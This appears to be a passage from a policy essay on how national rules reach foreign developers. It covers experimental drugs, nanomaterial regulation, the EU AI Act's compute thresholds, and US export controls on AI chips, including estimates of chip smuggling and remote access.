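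Critics answer that most experimental drugs fail, so early buyers usually pay for something that does not work. Science-Based Medicine cites drug approval rates of only 15 to 30%, which it says Montana accepts. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that regulation is the main obstacle. He said the FDA lets a company choose the patients, the disease and the dose, so if a drug cannot beat a placebo under those conditions, there is little reason to think it will work under worse ones. The comparison with approved drugs also supports Flanigan's argument less than it seems to, because those drugs have at least been through large trials for some other use.

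Critics say that charging patients for a treatment makes the evidence about it worse. Leigh Turner, who directs a health ethics centre at the University of California, Irvine, said that selling a treatment straight after a first trial blurs the line between research and business. He asked how anyone could trust data from authors who profit from the product, or keep track of patients who come on holiday. People who have spent $25,000 may also want to believe they feel better. Once a treatment is on sale, researchers have to persuade people to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when they could buy the treatment instead.

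The argument against delay is strongest for people who are dying and have nothing else to try, but the FDA already approves more than 99% of expanded access requests. Expanded access does less for people with painful conditions that will not kill them, and companies have little incentive to offer it because they can charge only enough to cover their costs. The case for early sale is weaker for healthy people who want to live longer, since they can wait for better evidence and have more to lose. Max More's objection to delay applies to them only if some treatment works, and a clinic that treats paying customers without a placebo group would take a very long time to find out which treatment works.

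## Rules on products sold in a home market: nanomaterials and AI

The FDA can influence companies on Roatán because some of them eventually want to sell in the United States. Any government with a large market has similar power over foreign laboratories that it cannot inspect. Its rules reach even further when companies also follow them in other markets, which is known as the Brussels effect.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, named the effect after the city where the main EU institutions sit. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the EU had spread its standards this way without needing other governments to cooperate. An interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), sets out five conditions:

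1. The market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The government has institutions able to write and enforce detailed rules.
3. It has the political will to make those rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Investors can take their money elsewhere, but consumers mostly stay where they are, though the customers of the Roatán clinics are an exception.
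5. The company cannot split its product or conduct by market, or would lose by doing so.

The fifth condition explains why companies follow some rules worldwide and others only locally. They may find it hard to follow different rules in different markets for legal reasons, as with international mergers, or because of technical limits, cost or reputation.

Suppose a company earns €100 million a year in the strict market and would spend €20 million to comply there. If following the rule elsewhere would cost another €5 million and maintaining a separate version would cost another €15 million, the company would follow the rule everywhere. If a separate version cost only €2 million, it would split the product. If it earned only €20 million in the strict market, it would leave that market in either case.

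### The nanotechnology moratorium and the Foresight guidelines

In nanotechnology, campaigners asked for a halt, but governments eventually wrote product rules instead. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, first asked heads of state to declare a moratorium at the 2002 Johannesburg summit on sustainable development, according to the Foresight Institute. The group's next report proposed ending all research on molecular manufacturing, the field of Drexler's assemblers, and stopping commercial production of new nanomaterials (Semiconductor Digest, 2003).

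ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) focused on nanomaterials. Sunscreens, cosmetics and wound dressings already contained nanoparticles, but regulators did not test these if they had approved the same substance in larger particles. This left a gap, because a small particle can react differently and reach parts of the body that a larger one cannot. Kalaugher's *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (2004) reported that Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had found the same gap. Ann Dowling, who chaired their study, wanted governments to close it with tighter rules on testing and labelling.

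That remedy is probably one reason why no government adopted the moratorium. Another was money, since the ETC Group itself cited a US forecast that the industry would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. In a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the dangers of molecular manufacturing, made the familiar argument that a global shutdown of research would drive the work underground and might create a black market. Nobody knew how to build an assembler, so there was also very little research to shut down.

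The Foresight Institute drafted voluntary rules for developing nanotechnology at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 and released the first public version in June 2000, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). Under later versions, developers should avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. Any such machine should need a fuel or part that does not exist in nature. It should also store its instructions in a code that a single copying error would scramble, so that a faulty copy could not work and the machines could not evolve.

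The fourth version turned the guidelines into scorecards on which developers, industry groups and governments rate themselves. The Foresight Institute's card for developers has eight items, each worth up to five points. A developer could score zero on all three items about self-replicating machines and still get 25 points out of 40.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, explained why the institute did not propose a ban. The raw material would be carbon, which is available everywhere, unlike a bomb's uranium or plutonium. Limits in open and democratic countries might not slow the work elsewhere, and China was already training many of the scientists it would need. Even a ban that was 99.99% effective could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Voluntary guidelines do not solve this weakest-link problem either, and Jacobstein acknowledged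 this by also calling for monitoring and defences. Jacobstein added that openly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines harder to get accepted. Since nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind, no developer has yet had to choose between following the guidelines and breaking them.

### European rules for nanomaterials

The materials were easier to regulate because companies wanted to sell them. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) if they make or import a tonne or more of it in the EU each year. Since January 2020, they have also had to describe the substance's nanoforms, according to ECHA's *Webinar on revised REACH annexes for nanomaterials* (2019). A nanoform is roughly a form in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres.

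Companies were slow to comply. ECHA had expected them to register nanoforms of about 300 substances. According to the National Law Review, they had registered 36 by February 2020, and half of the dossiers were incomplete. The Nanotechnology Industries Association reported that the number had reached 54 by the end of May and that 74% of submissions were complete. Those 54 substances were 18% of the number ECHA had expected, though its estimate may have been too high.

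Complete dossiers can still contain poor data. The German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025) reports that after five years, many dossiers lacked required data on what the nanoforms were and how they behaved. The ministry partly blamed a shortage of suitable international test methods. The full review, BAuA's *Information requirements for substances in nanoform* (2025), called the requirements a good first step and proposed changes to the law.

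Two pigment industry associations, Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), replied that there were no data gaps. They argued that many pigments have consisted of tiny particles for decades or even centuries, so older safety studies had tested the same material under another name. This is reasonable where a company can show that its product has not changed. But the associations' members wrote many of the dossiers, and an old study that did not record particle size cannot show which nanoform it tested.

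Cosmetics companies must mark nanomaterials in the list of ingredients and report them through an EU portal. In March 2023, the French government told Olive, who had asked about its checks in *Mieux contrôler et encadrer l'usage des nanoparticules*, that only six of 24 cosmetics sampled in 2021 had complied. Eleven of the 13 sun products contained a permitted form of titanium dioxide, but with smaller particles than the rules allowed. Of four textiles tested for silver nanoparticles, two contained them without the buyer being told, and another was advertised as containing them but had none.

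A later French survey found fewer problems. Inspectors checked documents at 31 businesses in 2024 and found irregularities at 23% of the premises, according to CosmeticOBS's *DGCCRF inspections for 2024–2025* (2026). The lower rate does not show that compliance improved, because the survey covered only one pigment, carbon black, and a company can keep good records about a product that would fail a laboratory test.

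Inspectors also have to work with several definitions of a nanomaterial. According to the French government's answer, EU chemicals law counts a material as nano only if at least 50% of its particles are small enough, while the rules for food and cosmetics have no such threshold. OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected an attempt to align the food definition with the others.

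The EU rule on titanium dioxide in food began in France, which suspended sales of food containing the white colouring, also called E171, from 2020. The EU withdrew its permission for the additive in 2022. However, companies can easily sell different recipes in different markets. Mars sold Skittles without titanium dioxide in Europe but kept using it in the American version until the end of 2024.

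Even a strict rule depends on checks at the border. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (January 2026) reported that one in three substances inspectors checked in imported mixtures lacked a REACH registration. Those checks covered chemicals generally, but nanoforms are probably harder to police because finding them takes an electron microscope or similar equipment.

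### Accepting each other's safety tests

Separate national rules cost less to follow if one set of tests satisfies them all. The OECD, which has 38 member countries, publishes standard methods for testing chemicals, and quality rules for the laboratories that use them. If a laboratory follows both, every member and the seven other countries that have joined the system must accept its data. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* puts the saving at €309 million a year. Each government still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough to sell.

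The OECD (2013) recommended that its members apply this system and their existing chemicals laws to nanomaterials, with adapted tests. Adapting the tests has taken a long time. National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026) describes two methods published that July, one for measuring how much dust a powder gives off and one for how fast nanomaterials dissolve. Until the OECD has published a method for a test, a company may have to repeat that test for each regulator.

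Governments can agree on shared tests more easily than on a ban, because shared tests do not require equally strict rules. They also make it easier for countries outside the EU to regulate. Canada, for example, assessed twelve nanomaterials or potential nanomaterials in about a year, according to the OECD's 2026 survey, and set conditions on a type of carbon nanotube because of the risk from inhaling it.

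### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to AI. It covers any company that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also cover a foreign company that sells nothing there, if people in the EU use its system's output.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. A developer must document how it built and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

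An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of the operations typically used in training per second, and in practice developers get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A developer that could devote a million such chips to one model would get there in about seven hours, so the threshold is low for the largest companies.

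The threshold of 10^25 operations can still miss a capable model that took little compute to train. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters in use by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Its successor, V3.2, needed some further training, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. Yet V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, but someone has to make the case, whereas the compute rule applies automatically.

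The Act's most detailed duties are for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. In July 2026, before most of these duties took effect, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The date for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were not ready, much as test methods had been missing for nanomaterials. Another reason was concern about European competitiveness, which relates to Bradford's third condition, political will.

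### Changed everywhere, changed in Europe or withheld

Companies have responded to European rules on AI in all three ways, sometimes with the same product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. When the service returned, new Italian users had to give their date of birth, and people across Europe could use a form to object to OpenAI training on their data. That week, OpenAI also gave users worldwide a switch to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI said it had planned the switch for months and that the Italian order was not the cause, so the switch is weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

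The case also suggests which duties companies will meet only in the countries that impose them. A company can add an age check for one country with a few lines of code. Training a second model for Europe would cost far more, so rules about how developers build and test a model are harder to confine to one market. But a company can avoid that cost by keeping the model out of the market.

Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation worldwide, gave several examples of companies delaying or withdrawing AI products in particular markets. Meta delayed its AI tools in the EU, and Apple said it would not bring its AI features there because of competition rules. In China, Apple removed generative AI apps from its store as new rules approached. OpenAI also cut off access from China in 2024, though political rivalry probably explains this better than the cost of compliance. Meta's assistant reached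 the EU in March 2025 with fewer features, and Apple's features reached European iPhones at the end of that month. Neither delay was mainly due to the AI Act, whose duties did not yet apply.

Fritz and Giardini think such withdrawals will spread if national rules continue to diverge. They compared 11 sets of AI rules and found that governments with the same aims often set different requirements. Both China and the EU require fairness, for example, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. Small companies suffer most, because they have less money to spend on complying with each set of rules.

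These differences also limit Bradford's claim that the stricter of two equally powerful regulators prevails. A company can follow the stricter of two limits on the same pollutant, but there may be no stricter rule to follow if one government requires a chatbot to avoid a political subject and another wants it to answer freely. Bradford noted that technology companies had not adopted China's stricter speech rules worldwide, because their customers elsewhere would object.

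### Research before the sale

Product law mostly does not apply to research. The few grams of a new nanomaterial that a laboratory might make are far below REACH's one-tonne limit. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

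These rules can still influence research through profits, much as the FDA's categories influenced what Life Biosciences studied. An AI company that expects to sell in Europe has reason to keep the records it will later need. A company with no plans to sell there can ignore this incentive.

A company can also benefit from a model without selling it. The Act's preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. An American developer could therefore use an unreleased model to write code and design experiments for its successor. The US government could try to intervene, since it has previously ordered a developer to withdraw particular models. The EU would have little power over the work until the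 developer wanted to sell something that resulted from it.

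## Export controls on AI chips

Unlike the EU, the United States can act before an AI developer has anything to sell, because most leading developers train their models on chips that American companies design. Its main tool is the export control, which requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or users. Since October 2022, it has used these controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. If the controls work, one country can slow laboratories in another without that country's consent, and premise 4 of the argument against national rules is false for frontier AI.

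### Few suppliers at each step

Engineers lay out an AI chip with specialised design software. A factory then builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, using light to print the pattern for each layer, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The factory cuts up the disc and places the pieces next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the circuits working. Other companies mount the finished chips in servers.

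| Step | Leading firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Older lithography machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
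| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro, Gigabyte | United States, Taiwan |

A country that lacks one of these steps can only partly make up for it by being good at another. China has capable chip designers and a large chipmaker, SMIC, but no EUV machines. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC reaches this density by printing a single layer in several passes on older machines, which lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

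Many of the firms in the table are foreign, but American law covers much of what they make. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls apply to foreign goods if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the government extended this rule to chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2020, to advanced computing chips generally in 2022 and to chipmaking machines in December 2024. TSMC uses American equipment, so it needs a US licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, even if the chip never enters the United States.

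Companies that ignore the rule can face large fines. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending Huawei $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

### Four years of changing rules

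The October 2022 rule restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600 and were therefore legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on H800s.

A year later, the government stopped using the speed of data exchange as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. This kept companies from buying many small chips instead. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the new rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less computing power but fast memory, which makes it useful for running already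 trained models.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in December 2024. By then, according to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory. The Congressional Research Service points out that rules take time to write, so buyers can learn of them early and stock up.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for most of the world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal, and everyone else faced national limits. The default limit for each country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions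 of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the national limit came to about 50,000 H100s.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it had no replacement ready. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this gave overseas units of Chinese companies a way to buy advanced chips. The Commerce Department closed this loophole about a year later with guidance that let those units keep using the chips they already had.

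Policy on direct sales to China also changed repeatedly. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and in August approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of licences for chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a limit on memory speed. It requires an American laboratory to test every shipment and caps each product's sales to China at half its sales in the United States.

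China's government was less eager to buy American chips than Washington expected. It has discouraged purchases to help its own industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, though in 2026 it made exceptions for the technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia H100 chip could still rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Computer exports from Taiwan to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

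The agency abandoned that position on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from other arms-embargoed countries, such as Russia and Iran. In H100s, the threshold is

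12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to exceed it.

The threshold still allows serious work. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s could do the training that DeepSeek-V3 needed in about four months, and would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over a year. A company could also rent chips from several data centres. This would not help much with training, where chips constantly exchange results, because BIS adds together centres that share their work. It would help with answering customers' questions, which many machines can do separately.

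Sellers must now check who owns the companies that rent from the data centres they supply. If a data centre's operator will not or cannot say, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Operators that start renting to Chinese companies after receiving their chips need a licence to do so. Those that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

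A separate licence requirement covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies to advanced chips whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with exceptions for approved buyers.

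The rule has two gaps. It exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports it. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. A Chinese company that lost access to its rented chips in Malaysia could therefore rent the same number in Texas without breaking this rule.

Its legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that the agency thought it lacked the power. The House passed such a bill, but it has not become law. BIS now says that its 2023 rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It has told companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves.

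The first effects came within days. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia stopped its partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Some banks stopped lending to a Singapore company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. An executive at another cloud provider said nobody knew how to apply for the licence.

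### How many chips got through

Every estimate of chip smuggling is indirect because smugglers don't report their sales. The most thorough study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all AI compute in China. Across the 90% range, the share runs from roughly a fifth to more than half.

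Epoch AI approached the total from two directions. On the supply side, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In simplified form,

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

If half of the 300,000 really reached China, the estimated total depends heavily on how much of all smuggling has come to light. The total would be under 190,000 if 80% had, 600,000 if a quarter had, and 1.5 million if only 10% had. Epoch AI's middle assumption is close to a quarter, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. This is a reasonable guess, but chip smuggling may be detected at a different rate.

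On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, using reporters' interviews with sellers. The middle estimate was 530,000 from the supply side and 700,000 from the demand side. A few of the same cases appear in both, which makes their rough agreement less reassuring. Two earlier estimates by other groups don't provide independent support either, because one supplied much of the demand-side method and the other built on it.

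Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

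Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. The US government began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. But The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company rented much of its capacity to Alibaba, so its chips may have served Chinese developers without entering China.

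Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on allegations. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because exporters in Malaysia have reason to hide the shipments, while importers in China can sell the chips legally. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or half as many if the importers declared black-market prices twice as high. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

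Direct evidence covers much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. It also found 50 suspicious shipments in trade data, worth $13.4 million. Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). These finds show that smuggling happens and reveal some of the routes, but they provide very little evidence of its scale.

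Chips sold legally can still end up in a restricted country. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that a rack of 72 B300 chips, equal to about 245 H100s, was found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which built the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had the necessary permits and that the customer had signed a promise not to resell to restricted destinations.

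The profits help explain why people risk smuggling chips. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If it caught a quarter of offenders and fined them the maximum, the average fine across all offenders would be half the sale's value, no more than the lowest markup. Individuals also face the threat of prison, which changes that calculation. For buyers, even black-market chips could be good value. Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for legal H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Even at twice their original price, the Supermicro servers would have cost less than half as much per H100-equivalent, though the H20's fast memory makes up for some of the difference.

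Rented chips may matter as much as smuggled ones. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* reports that the think tank expects about three-quarters of the overseas capacity to be in Southeast Asia. If so, nearly a fifth of China's total capacity would be in the region that the November rule targets. ChinaTalk's estimate for all rented chips was higher, at two-fifths, so the size of this loophole is uncertain. The new rule may also make the forecast for 2027 obsolete.

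### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics often object that export controls speed up the self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can then afford to improve its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the United States should keep selling to China so that Chinese companies stay dependent on American technology.

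Demand for Huawei's chips gives the objection some support. The company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, due in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Nvidia's software is better than Huawei's largely because leading developers have spent years finding its faults, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could now do the same for Huawei.

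But rising sales are weak evidence that Huawei can catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that Nvidia's are several times more powerful on average. That is equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

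The 4% also depends heavily on foreign help. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed, which matters for running models, than on computing power. Even measured by memory speed, Chinese HBM would support only about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

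These estimates suggest that Huawei lacks components more than customers. If so, selling more Nvidia chips to China would do little to reduce Huawei's output in the short run, since Huawei could probably still sell nearly everything it made. The Nvidia chips would instead add to China's total computing power. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed customers make it safer to invest in new memory factories. Yet China would probably seek self-sufficiency under any American policy. It set out in 2014, well before these controls, to build a complete chip industry, and it has discouraged purchases of the American chips it is allowed to buy.

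Withholding chips gives Huawei customers, but withholding lithography machines and memory keeps it from serving them. A government that took the objection seriously might relax the controls on chips but would have no reason to relax those on machinery. Finished chips are also much easier to smuggle than an EUV lithography machine, which is the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance by its maker.

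Huawei's output may still be enough for many purposes. The 880,000 H100-equivalents it will make in 2026 are close to the million that Epoch AI says could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In practice they would support fewer, because Huawei's software is poor. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but equal to more than half of all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025.

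### Why other countries have to help

The United States cannot control exports of chipmaking equipment through its own law alone. The foreign direct product rule depends on American content, so foreign suppliers could escape it by finding substitutes, and governments that resented the rule could encourage them to do so. The United States therefore negotiated with the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and with Japan, which has its own equipment makers. It also changed its own rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that the equipment controls of October 2023 were apparently meant to match Dutch and Japanese ones. The extension of December 2024 exempted countries with similar policies. Differences remain, and some members of Congress want to compel both countries to match American limits.

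Taiwan's importance became clear when engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, and found circuits made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had used other design firms as intermediaries, so TSMC was in effect working for a customer it was not allowed to serve. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat by requiring a licence when a factory makes advanced chips for a designer that the US government has neither approved nor authorised.

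Enforcement also depends on countries along the smuggling routes, because American officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without permission. Under US pressure, Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025, but The Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government still says it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Washington has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia therefore has to choose between two large customers, the US and China, and Chinese demand has paid for much of its data centre boom.

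China has chokepoints of its own. It supplies most of the world's rare earth magnets, which go into cars, electronics and weapons, and it cut off exports to the United States in 2025. That July, the US government dropped its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming sales of Nvidia chips was also part of the deal, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Controls that the US government can trade away give it bargaining power, but they make it harder to ask the Dutch or Japanese to give up sales for security.

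### What the controls have bought

The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than its companies wanted to buy. The size of the shortfall is unknown because nobody knows how many chips they would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought another 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, for instance, smuggling made up for about a fifth of the loss, and rented chips made up for some of the rest. Huawei's chips are evidently not a full replacement, since Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

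Export controls affect China's AI models less than its hardware, because Chinese developers can learn from American work without owning American chips. The controls limit how many models China can train and how many customers it can serve more than they limit how capable its best model can be.

Export controls on AI chips do not slow AI research worldwide. Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can supply, so a chip that cannot go to China usually goes to someone else. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales reflects this shortage by requiring exporters to certify that their sales to China will not delay any American order. These controls move computing power from one country to others, often to the country that is already ahead.

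Export controls could still help a government that wanted to slow its own AI companies. A leading country that fears being overtaken can pause for longer if its rival has fewer chips. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the United States will keep its advantage in chips until at least 2030, though so far it has used that advantage to develop AI faster.

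## AI models, methods and people that cross borders

Despite chip controls, Chinese developers can still benefit from American work by reading published research, downloading open-weight models, training on the outputs of closed models and hiring people who have worked at American laboratories. Governments have far more power over some of these routes than others.

### Published methods

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Secret methods can spread almost as quickly as published ones once other laboratories know that a result is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its own method. Within weeks, academic groups had reproduced parts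 of that method on small models.

A published method saves other developers many failed experiments, but they still need chips, data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Publication therefore helps a few well-equipped rivals much more than it helps everyone else.

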